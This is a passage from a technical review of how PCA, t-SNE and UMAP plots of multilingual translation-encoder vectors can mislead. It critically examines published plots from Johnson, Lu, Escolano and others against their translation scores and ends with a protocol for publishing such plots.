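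*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) brings the method closer to module swapping because it uses models trained separately, each on one language. The experiment inserts an English model's internal vectors for a country name into a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model that is completing a sentence about a different country's capital. It compares four kinds of vector: the unchanged English vectors, the same vectors after a fitted rotation, the receiving model's own vectors for the country, and random vectors with matching overall statistics. Comparing the unchanged vectors with the rotated ones distinguishes a mismatch in coordinates from a mismatch in content.

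The test is still easier than translation. It counts any increase in the probability of the inserted country's capital as a success. A random change could produce such an increase about half the time, so the random vectors are an essential control. The receiving model also gets the rest of the sentence in its own language, whereas a translation decoder gets all its information about the source from the encoder.

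## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn sentence vectors into a picture

Similarity scores and probes sum up thousands of sentences in one number. Many papers on multilingual encoders also include a scatter plot in which each point is a sentence and each colour is a language. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP produce such plots by reducing each averaged encoder vector, which may have 512 numbers, to two coordinates. They preserve different properties of the vectors, so the same sentences can look mixed in one plot and separate in another. This can mislead readers who take mixed colours as a sign of a common representation and separate colours as a sign that there isn't one.

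### From encoder output to plot

1. Choose a layer. The decoder usually uses only the top layer of the encoder, so plots of lower layers are less relevant to whether modules can be swapped.
2. Turn each sentence into one vector, usually by pooling. If researchers pad the sentences and join the token vectors end to end instead, sentence length affects the picture.
3. Choose the sentences. They should be translations of one another, because otherwise separate groups may only reflect different topics.
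4. Fit the reduction, either on all the languages together or on one language whose reduction is then applied to the others.
5. Draw the points. Colours show the languages but not which points are translations of each other. A tool described by Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual, Multi-scale and Multi-layer Visualization of Intermediate Representations*, therefore draws arrows from a selected sentence to its translations.

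### PCA

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. A plot normally shows the vectors' coordinates along the first two directions.

PCA amounts to rotating the vectors and keeping only two coordinates, so distances can shrink but never grow. Sentences that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the original space, but sentences that overlap may still differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out.

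The share of variance in the first two components indicates how much a PCA plot leaves out. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, so the average squared distance between paragraphs in the plot was 6.6% of the original. The PCA plot was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed groups of paragraphs on recognisable topics.

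### t-SNE

*t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding* (t-SNE) is designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours. Here xᵢ is a point in the original space and yᵢ is the corresponding point in the plot.

1. For each point i, give every other point j a weight proportional to exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Choose σᵢ so that the weights are spread over a set number of neighbours, called the *perplexity*. As with a decoder's perplexity, this is roughly the number of equally likely options. Typical values are 5 to 50.
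3. Average the weight that i gives j and the weight that j gives i, and divide by the number of points. This gives pᵢⱼ.
4. In the plot, give each pair a weight qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), again scaled to add up to 1.
5. Move the points step by step to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

The sum penalises drawing close neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. Because σᵢ is smaller where points are dense, t-SNE also spreads out dense groups and compresses sparse ones. The original distances therefore affect the picture mainly by determining which points are neighbours.

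t-SNE produces positions for the points it is given, not a formula for placing new ones, so researchers normally have to fit all the languages together.

### UMAP

*Uniform manifold approximation and projection* (UMAP) first links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the resulting graph in the plane. The link to the nearest neighbour has strength 1 however far away that neighbour is, and links to the others weaken with their extra distance. In the layout, linked points attract each other and all points repel each other.

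The *number of neighbours* works much like perplexity. The *minimum distance* controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot, so it affects how the groups look but not the graph.

According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP pulls points together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes its groups more compact. The extra white space between groups comes from the method and is not evidence that the original groups were farther apart.

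UMAP can place new points on an existing plot, but their positions can be misleading. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) fitted UMAP to cell data, then used it to place points drawn uniformly at random. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells. Similarly, a plot fitted on English sentence vectors could make another language's vectors look more like the English ones than they are.

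### Two languages with the same meanings

Suppose an English encoder and a French encoder each produce vectors of 11 numbers. The first number is always 5 for English and −5 for French. The other ten represent meaning and are identical for a sentence and its translation. They vary independently across sentences, each with variance 1. Both languages have the same number of sentences.

The variance along the language axis is 25, and the ten meaning axes together add 10, so language accounts for 25/35 of the total. Subtracting each language's average vector leaves only the variance along the meaning axes.

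| | Unchanged vectors | Language means removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the translation | 100 | 0 |
| Average squared distance to other sentences in the same language | 20 | 20 |
| Average squared distance to other sentences in the other language | 120 | 20 |
| Share of variance on the first component | 71% | 10% |

With the unchanged vectors, the first principal component shows only language. The plot consists of two parallel rows of points, 10 units apart. Each sentence is directly opposite its translation, but this is hard to see unless lines connect the pairs.

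t-SNE draws two islands. With σ = 1, an English neighbour at a squared distance of 8 has a weight of e⁻⁴, or 0.018, before scaling. The French translation has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². UMAP also draws two islands, because with several hundred sentences and 15 neighbours each, practically all the links are within one language. Moving the languages to plus and minus 50 would hardly change either picture, since the weights and links between them are already negligible.

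Yet even before the means are removed, retrieval is perfect, because every English sentence's nearest French vector is its translation. Removing the means makes the two vectors in each translation pair identical, so the English and French clouds coincide in all three kinds of plot. Translations don't line up this exactly in real encoders, and Libovický and colleagues found that removing the means corrected only about a third of retrieval errors. The plots also don't show whether a decoder uses the language axis, so we can't use them to determine whether swapping the encoders would work.

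Fitting PCA on English alone, a small change to the procedure, reverses the result. The language axis then has no variance, so all the components are directions of meaning. French sentences projected onto them land exactly on their English translations, and the plot shows complete overlap for the same vectors.

The first component also depends on the balance of languages. If a share s of the sentences is French, the variance along the language axis is 100s(1 − s). With one French sentence in every hundred, this is 0.99, just below the variance of each meaning axis, so the first component no longer shows language.

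The islands also depend on having few meaning axes. With 511 axes, each still with variance 1, the average squared distance between two English sentences is 1,022, while the squared distance between a sentence and its translation is still 100. Each sentence's nearest neighbour is then its translation, so t-SNE and UMAP tend to place the two side by side. PCA still separates the languages on its first component, though that component now accounts for only 4.7% of the variance. Encoder vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so real data fall somewhere between the case with few meaning axes and the case with 511.

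### Settings and starting positions

The effects of t-SNE's settings are easiest to see in artificial data with a known structure. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the groups came out about the same size. They also plotted three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the groups looked equally spaced. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well.

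They also tested t-SNE on pure noise, using 500 random points in 100 dimensions with no groups. The plot showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2 and an even cloud at 30. A pattern that appears only after tuning the plot may therefore not exist in the data.

t-SNE and UMAP also need starting positions, which can be random or come from a simpler method. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, tested this with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From random positions, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Starting t-SNE from a PCA plot, and UMAP from *Laplacian eigenmaps* (a layout computed from the neighbour graph), recovered the circle.

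They then used three collections of between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. The table shows how well distances in the plot correlate with distances in the original data, and how well the positions of points in a plot of a sample correlate with their positions in a plot of the full collection.

| Method and starting positions | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
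| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The starting positions made more difference than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. Earlier researchers who credited UMAP with a better overall layout had compared it with t-SNE started from random positions. If a paper doesn't report the starting positions, readers can't tell whether its language groups would be arranged the same way in a second run. A repeatable layout can still be inaccurate, as the low distance correlations for the third collection show.

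### Lost distances and the case for exploration

No flat picture can preserve all the distances. In 511 dimensions, 512 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane at most three can. Chari and Pachter measured the distortion in single-cell gene activity data, where these plots are common. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in t-SNE and UMAP plots. On average, fewer than 14 were the same.

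Another of their tests closely resembles checking whether languages overlap. They used data on mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, which had been merged with a statistical method to remove differences between the two sources. For each cell, they counted how many neighbours came from the same source. With one way of scaling the data, the sources were well mixed in the original data but looked more separate in the plot. With another, some cells originally had neighbours only from their own source, but the plot showed the two sources well mixed. A plot of English and French encodings could also make the languages look more separate or more mixed than they are.

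Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in a reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that the scores measured only distances. When they predicted a cell's type from its neighbours in the plot, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% with PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data.

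Their defence is convincing for broad groups but helps less with translations. The plots preserved between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, so a cell's neighbours in the plot were usually of the right type but mostly not the same cells as in the original data. A plot of sentences with this accuracy might put texts about football together but still fail to put a sentence next to its translation, and judging whether two encoders match requires that finer detail.

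### What t-SNE can hide

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers groups that are well separated in the original data. However, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clear groups in a plot do not prove that the original groups were well separated.

Their proof uses the weights in the first step of t-SNE. Adding a constant C to all the squared distances between different points multiplies every weight around point i by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). Scaling the weights around each point to sum to 1 cancels this factor, so t-SNE produces the same plot if it starts from the same positions.

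Adding the same amount to every squared distance can greatly reduce the separation between groups, which the *silhouette score* measures. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average score over all points is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for groups with hardly any separation. For the unchanged English and French vectors in the example, a is about 4.4 and b about 10.9, so the score is 0.60. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance raises a to about 31.9 and b to about 33.5, and the score falls to 0.05, but t-SNE still produces the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that the score of the original vectors can be made as close to zero as desired without changing the plot.

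Nearly identical datasets can also produce very different pictures. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, both t-SNE and UMAP produced completely different pictures. High-dimensional data are often close to this condition because the distances between points tend to be similar.

A single point can also hide real groups. In one experiment, t-SNE correctly showed 400 points in 2,000 dimensions as two groups. When the researchers added one point at the average of all the points, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot. PCA still showed both groups. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could change its plot considerably. In a test on language-model vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding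 220 points halved the silhouette score of the five topics in the t-SNE plot.

t-SNE is also unreliable for finding unusual points. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how far it can place one point from all the rest, however remote that point was originally. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. A sentence that an encoder represents very badly might therefore look normal in a t-SNE plot.

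Better software cannot remove the problem entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* proves that, for almost all datasets, any method that draws the data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent which points are neighbours.

### How researchers use the plots

These warnings have had limited effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such plots to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, often for purposes that neither suits, such as comparing distances between groups. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 researchers interviewed, all of whom use the plots, said they chose UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

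Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding groups and close neighbours. They consider PCA better for judging how far apart labelled groups are, which is often the purpose of plots coloured by language. They also recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers, based on a study of how well people did this with different plots. The fraud example is a reason for caution about that recommendation, at least when the outliers are far from everything else.

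*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and also found that misinterpretation was common.

### Reading a plot of several languages

- If languages overlap in a PCA plot, they have similar values along the two directions shown, which may hold only a few per cent of the variance. Overlap in t-SNE or UMAP suggests that sentences have neighbours in other languages, but researchers should count those neighbours in the original vectors.
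- Separate languages in a PCA plot really do differ, though perhaps only by a constant offset. In t-SNE and UMAP, separation usually means that few close neighbours cross between languages, which is also compatible with perfectly matching meanings. Removing each language's mean and drawing the plot again shows how much of the separation was due to an offset.
- The width of a gap is a minimum for the original distance in PCA, provided that the axes keep the original scale. It is not a measure of distance in t-SNE or UMAP.
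- Neighbouring points in t-SNE and UMAP are likely to come from the same broad region of the original space. Whether a particular sentence is closest to its translation is a question for retrieval on the full vectors.

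## What published plots of multilingual encoders show

Most published plots of multilingual translation models come from papers that also report BLEU scores, so readers can compare each plot with how well the decoders translated from the same vectors.

### English, Japanese and Korean in shared clusters

The best-known plot is in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Johnson, Schuster and colleagues trained a shared model on English–Japanese and English–Korean data. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and translated each version into the other two, which gave 444 translations. They then used t-SNE to plot 9,978 context vectors in three dimensions. Context vectors are the weighted sums of encoder outputs that the decoder receives as it writes each token, so the plot doesn't show the encoder outputs themselves. Each translation appeared as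 a strand of about 22 points.

The strands formed clusters, each generally containing the translations of one sentence. In a close-up of a sentence about the stratosphere, all three source languages appeared together. The researchers coloured the points by sentence as well as by language, so readers could see whether translations were close to each other. However, the paper's zero-shot results do not include a score for Japanese–Korean, the only untrained pair in the plot.

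The plot of 153 sentences from another model, trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, was less tidy. Many translations from Portuguese to Spanish, a direction the model had not been trained on, formed a large separate region, and translations in that region tended to have lower BLEU scores. Across the whole test set, direct Portuguese-to-Spanish translation scored 21.62, compared with 30.91 for pivoting through English.

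To measure how distance relates to quality, Johnson and colleagues used the original vectors of 1,024 numbers. They compared each zero-shot translation with a translation of the same sentence from a trained language pair. Two translations can differ in length, so they treated each one as a path through its context vectors and compared the paths at equally spaced points. For example, a path of three vectors can be compared with a path of five by adding the midpoints between neighbouring vectors to the shorter path.

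The average distance between the paths had a correlation of −0.42 with BLEU, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality. The correlation is evidence about distances between the original vectors, not about positions in the plot. It also doesn't establish that larger distances cause worse translations. The decoder computes its attention weights partly from the words it has already generated, so an early mistake in a translation may change the context vectors that follow.

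Johnson and colleagues concluded that the plots show a form of interlingua "between all involved language pairs", which is a broader claim than their own Portuguese–Spanish plot supports.

### Twelve points from a shared layer

The plot by Lu and colleagues (2018) has only 12 points, representing four sentences, each in English, French and Russian. They averaged the 50 vectors that their shared layer produced for each sentence and used PCA to reduce the result to two dimensions. Translations of the same sentence were close together and far from the other sentences.

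The four sentences came from United Nations documents and covered very different topics: Greece and government bonds, forests, a table of training activities, and nuclear weapons. An encoder that recorded only the topic could produce the same plot. Four sentences that differed only in one word, such as "asleep" in one and "awake" in another, would have been a much harder test.

Direct translation between French and Russian scored lower than pivoting, a loss the plot did not show. French to Russian scored 18.24 BLEU, compared with 20.87 for pivoting, and Russian to French scored 21.61, compared with 27.34. A plot of the version trained without autoencoding, which scored below 1 BLEU between French and Russian, would have been a more useful comparison. If its 12 points had formed the same four groups, the grouping would not have indicated whether translation worked.

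### Turkish, Kazakh and English in separate clusters

In 2018, Escolano and colleagues used UMAP to plot the encoder outputs of their Turkish–English model. The two languages formed separate clusters, and the distance between a sentence and its translation varied from pair to pair. The model still translated almost as well as dedicated models. Both decoders had trained with both encoders, so they could learn to use vectors from either cluster.

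The 2019 plot by Escolano and colleagues covers 381 sentences in Turkish, Kazakh and English. The sentences again formed one cluster per language, although the larger Turkish–English model behind the plot translated slightly better than dedicated models. The Kazakh encoder, added later, also outperformed a dedicated model when paired with the English decoder (4.44 BLEU compared with 3.82), though both scores are very low.

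The researchers suggest that the languages stayed apart because the correlation distance does not control the scale of the vectors. It also does not control their average position, which is a more direct reason for separate clusters. But neither property can fully explain the position of the Kazakh cluster, because the Kazakh encoder was trained only on translation error.

Sentence length may have contributed. The sentences averaged only 3.6 words in Turkish, 3.8 in Kazakh and 4.8 in English. If the researchers padded the sentences, the English ones would have had less padding, which alone could have moved them away from the others. The paper does not describe how the researchers turned each sentence into a single vector.

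The example translations printed with this plot cannot be used as evidence. The same English sentences appear in another of the group's 2019 papers, where the labels are Spanish, English and French instead of English, Turkish and Kazakh. The supposed translations from Turkish match the reference word for word, which makes sense only if they came from autoencoding English.

### One model plotted in three places

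That other paper has the most informative plots. They show the Spanish–English system to which Escolano and colleagues had added French and German encoders. The researchers chose 130 test sentences of similar length to minimize padding, and used UMAP to plot them in all four languages at three places in the system.

| Place | What the plot showed |
|---|---|
| Output of the four encoders | Clusters by language, without complete overlap |
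| Last attention block of the English decoder | English, French and German together, except for a small German cluster; Spanish apart |
| Last attention block of the Spanish decoder | Some sentences in the same place for all four languages, others far apart |

The encoder plot compares the vectors that the encoders produce for the same meaning, while the decoder plots compare the states a decoder reaches after using those vectors. These states can be similar even if the vectors differ. For example, if the English decoder doesn't use the displacement between French and German encodings, or cancels it, the clusters in the encoder plot will merge inside the decoder.

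A decoder's last layers also come just before it chooses words, so two encodings that lead to the same English sentence will tend to produce similar vectors there. A decoder plot therefore partly shows whether the outputs agree, which researchers can check more directly by comparing the translations.

Similarity between the decoder's vectors may not come from the source sentence either, because those vectors also depend on the words written so far. If the researchers gave the decoder the reference translation word by word, instead of letting it continue its own output, the vectors would look similar for every source language even if the decoder ignored the encoders. The paper does not say which method they used. Plotting the decoder's vectors for encodings of unrelated sentences would have shown how much of the similarity comes from the decoder alone.

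Escolano and colleagues think the overlap in the English decoder arose because the decoder was frozen while the French and German encoders trained, so those encoders adapted to it. The Spanish encoder trained with the decoder before it was frozen, when the decoder could also adapt to Spanish. The translation scores give this explanation some support, since translation into English fell further short of a dedicated model from Spanish than from French or German. But the raw scores don't match the pattern in the plot, because Spanish still scored higher than German. With only three source languages, neither comparison is strong evidence.

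For individual sentences, the researchers found that closeness in the Spanish decoder did not go with better translations. They give three examples:

- A sentence about taking part in a project had similar vectors for all four languages, and the researchers judged that the outputs kept its meaning. This is generous, because the output from German is about bringing people into the project.
- "Caja Libre!" also had similar vectors, but the French encoding produced "librecorrespondinte" and the German one "cisiguinente", neither of which is a Spanish word.
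- A question about applying a definition in everyday life had vectors that were far apart, yet the outputs mostly kept its meaning.

These cases prove that exceptions exist, but not that there is no relationship overall. Escolano and colleagues do not report a correlation like the one Johnson and colleagues calculated. The second example does show how a plot can mislead, because a decoder that cannot use any of the encodings it receives may end up in much the same state for all of them.

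### What later papers made of these plots

Citations have made these findings less clear. Escolano and colleagues wrote that their clusters by language resembled those reported by Lu and colleagues, but the sentences in Lu and colleagues' plot cluster by meaning. In the paper on Turkish and Kazakh, Escolano and colleagues cited *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) for similar clusters in a shared model, but that paper contains no cluster plot.

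Arivazhagan and colleagues plotted the average cosine distance between context vectors for 100 sentences in English, German and French over the course of training. The distance fell at first and then levelled off. It fell further when they added a loss that rewarded similar encodings of translations, and German-to-French translation rose from 17.00 to 25.85 BLEU, close to the 26.25 achieved by pivoting. This line graph tracked translation quality better than most of the scatter plots, but it could not show that about 40% of the original model's German-to-French outputs were not in French, which was one of the model's main faults.

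More recently, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* cited Johnson and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Escolano and colleagues for the finding that related meanings cluster together across languages. It added that nobody had measured how strongly they do so for each language. However, the plots of encoder outputs in the 2019 paper show the languages separated from each other.

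### Mixed languages in the 2022 plot

In 2022, Escolano and colleagues used UMAP to plot 100 sentences in English, German, French, Spanish and Russian, once for their separate encoders and once for a shared model. The languages looked mixed in both plots, although translations did not fall at exactly the same point. They presented the plots only as a brief qualitative illustration.

However, the two models clearly differed in both their probe results and their zero-shot scores, and the shared model did better with Russian input on both. The plots and the decoding results therefore disagree in both directions.

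| Encoder outputs | Languages in the plot | Translation with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish–English, 2018 | Apart | Within 0.3 BLEU of dedicated models |
| Four languages, 2019 | Apart | French and German within 1.4 of dedicated models into English, but 10 to 11 below pivoting into Spanish |
| Separate encoders, 2022 | Mixed | From Russian without training data, 2.3 below the shared model |

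The languages were separate in 2019 but mixed in 2022, which is surprising because only the 2019 training of the initial system rewarded similar vectors. One possible reason is that the initial encoders of 2022 shared several decoders during training. But the plotted sentences also differed, and the papers give too little detail about their UMAP settings to rule those out as a cause.

The researchers did not plot their system trained only on English-centred data, which would have been an ideal test case because it could not translate between the other languages. If that system's languages had also looked mixed, the plot would have shown that languages can look mixed even when modules cannot be swapped.

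### Claims made with the visualisation tool

Most of these UMAP plots came from versions of the same software, which Escolano and colleagues described in a separate 2019 paper. The current version shows sentences in one panel and their tokens in another. It can also show all the layers of a decoder side by side.

The paper states that UMAP "does show interpretable distances", but a "not" is probably missing, because the sentence begins with "Even if" and goes on to say that the plots can still give hints. Users need to know that UMAP does not show interpretable distances.

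In the view of several layers, lines connect the translations that differ most, but only if their cosine distance is above 1, meaning an angle of more than 90 degrees. Translations 89 degrees apart get no line, so a plot without lines is not evidence that the encodings match. The paper does not specify whether the software computes the distance from the original vectors or from the two plotted coordinates. If it uses the plotted coordinates, the angle depends on where UMAP happened to put the origin.

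The researchers used this view on the six layers of a decoder with English, French and Spanish input. They saw parallel sentences draw closer in the higher layers, especially 4 and 5, and suggested that these layers carry the most meaning. They judged this by eye and did not score any layer. UMAP does not keep distances on the same scale across plots, so a group that looks tighter in layer 5 may not be tighter in the original vectors. If the sentences do converge there, it may be because the decoder is about to output the same words. Retrieval scores for each layer would test whether the sentences converge, but not why.

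Another example in the paper concerns gender bias in ELMo, an older language model. The researchers plotted 1,019 sentences about a friend's occupation, in versions with "him" and "her". The tokens of "financial manager" from the two versions were far apart, but those of "personal financial advisor" were close together. The researchers concluded from these two phrases that the vectors encode gender bias. Interactive software makes it easy to find such a contrast by looking through many points, so the contrast needs a test on occupations chosen beforehand.

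### A protocol for a plot worth publishing

The problems with these plots suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose the sentences, the layer and the pooling method before drawing anything. Include several hundred sentences, some of which differ by only one important word.
2. Draw the plot from several starting positions and with several settings. Repeat it with models trained from different random weights, because a stable drawing of one model may still show an accident of that training run.
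3. Connect each sentence to its translation. Then connect it to a randomly chosen sentence in the other language instead. If the lines are about as short, closeness in the plot has nothing to do with shared meaning.
4. Subtract each language's mean and draw the plot again. Estimate the means on other sentences, so that the plotted ones do not influence the correction.
5. Compute retrieval in the original vectors and count how many of each sentence's neighbours are in other languages. With 130 sentences in each of four languages, random retrieval between two languages would be right 0.8% of the time. If the languages were completely mixed, about 75% of a sentence's neighbours would be in other languages.
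6. Report cross-decoding scores for every language pair in the plot, with pivot scores for comparison. Include one system whose modules are known not to work together.

### How newer plots compare

Several newer plots test methods designed to bring languages together. *Contrastive Learning for Many-to-many Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) plotted 34,260 sentence vectors and reported that its method brought three languages much closer. Its training directly rewards similar vectors for translations, so the plot mainly confirms that the training worked. *Improving Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation with Universal Representations and Cross-Mappings* (2022) used t-SNE on German, Italian and Dutch, and took the overlap as confirmation of a good universal representation. It used all the test sentences available in the three languages, which avoids hand-picking. But it interpreted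 the ordinary model's separate clusters as a failure to align the languages, although a constant offset between them could produce the same clusters.

*Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core* (2026) connects a language model to a translation model and aligns them using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of vectors. In t-SNE plots, the two sets of sentence vectors were largely separate without this step and overlapped when it was included. The paper takes the overlap as a sign of better alignment between tokens, but each point is an average over a whole sentence, and averages can match even when the tokens do not.

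The choice of what to compare can also determine the result. *LCS* (2024) plotted 2,000 United Nations sentences for models that place the language tags differently. When the encoder received only a source-language tag, the outlines for different target languages overlapped almost perfectly. This is expected, because such an encoder has no information about the target language. For its other comparisons, the paper also measured cosine similarity, which gave the same ranking as the amount of overlap. Qu and colleagues produced two quite different pictures. In one, encodings clustered by the family of the target language, while in the other, sentences from four language families overlapped with English sentences when all had English as the target.

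Recent plots of decoder-only language models also appear to conflict. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) used PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and found that languages separate in the early and late layers but mix in the middle ones. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found three clear language clusters even in the middle of a small Llama model. It used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, repeated the analysis on TED talks and measured how distinct the clusters were. The models and texts differ, but both findings could hold even for one model, because vectors can share most of their structure across languages and still have a language-specific offset.

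In *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), an intervention improved results in several languages while their t-SNE clusters stayed distinct or moved further apart. Closeness to English did not predict which languages gained.

Some researchers rely more on measurements than on plots. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentence pairs from that of translations, which is a numerical version of the control in step 3. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) used the encoder of Meta's translation model NLLB-200 to study words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. He divided the typical distance between words for different concepts by the distance between words for the same concept. For isolated words, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 for shuffled data. Subtracting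 each language's mean raised it to 2.46.

Mathewson also found that the language offset accounted for 25.7% of the variance for isolated words but only 3.8% when he put the same words into an English sentence. The surrounding English made the languages look more alike, so a plot of those vectors alone would have misrepresented the encoder.

Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) come closest to the protocol in *Omnilingual SONAR*, a successor to SONAR. Their UMAP plots include sentences altered to resemble the original but mean something else, and they warn that UMAP can mislead. They also report retrieval scores and translation results. A speech encoder trained only on transcribed recordings reached 97% of the translation performance of SeamlessM4T, a model built for speech translation. This result is much stronger evidence of compatibility than any arrangement of points in a plot.
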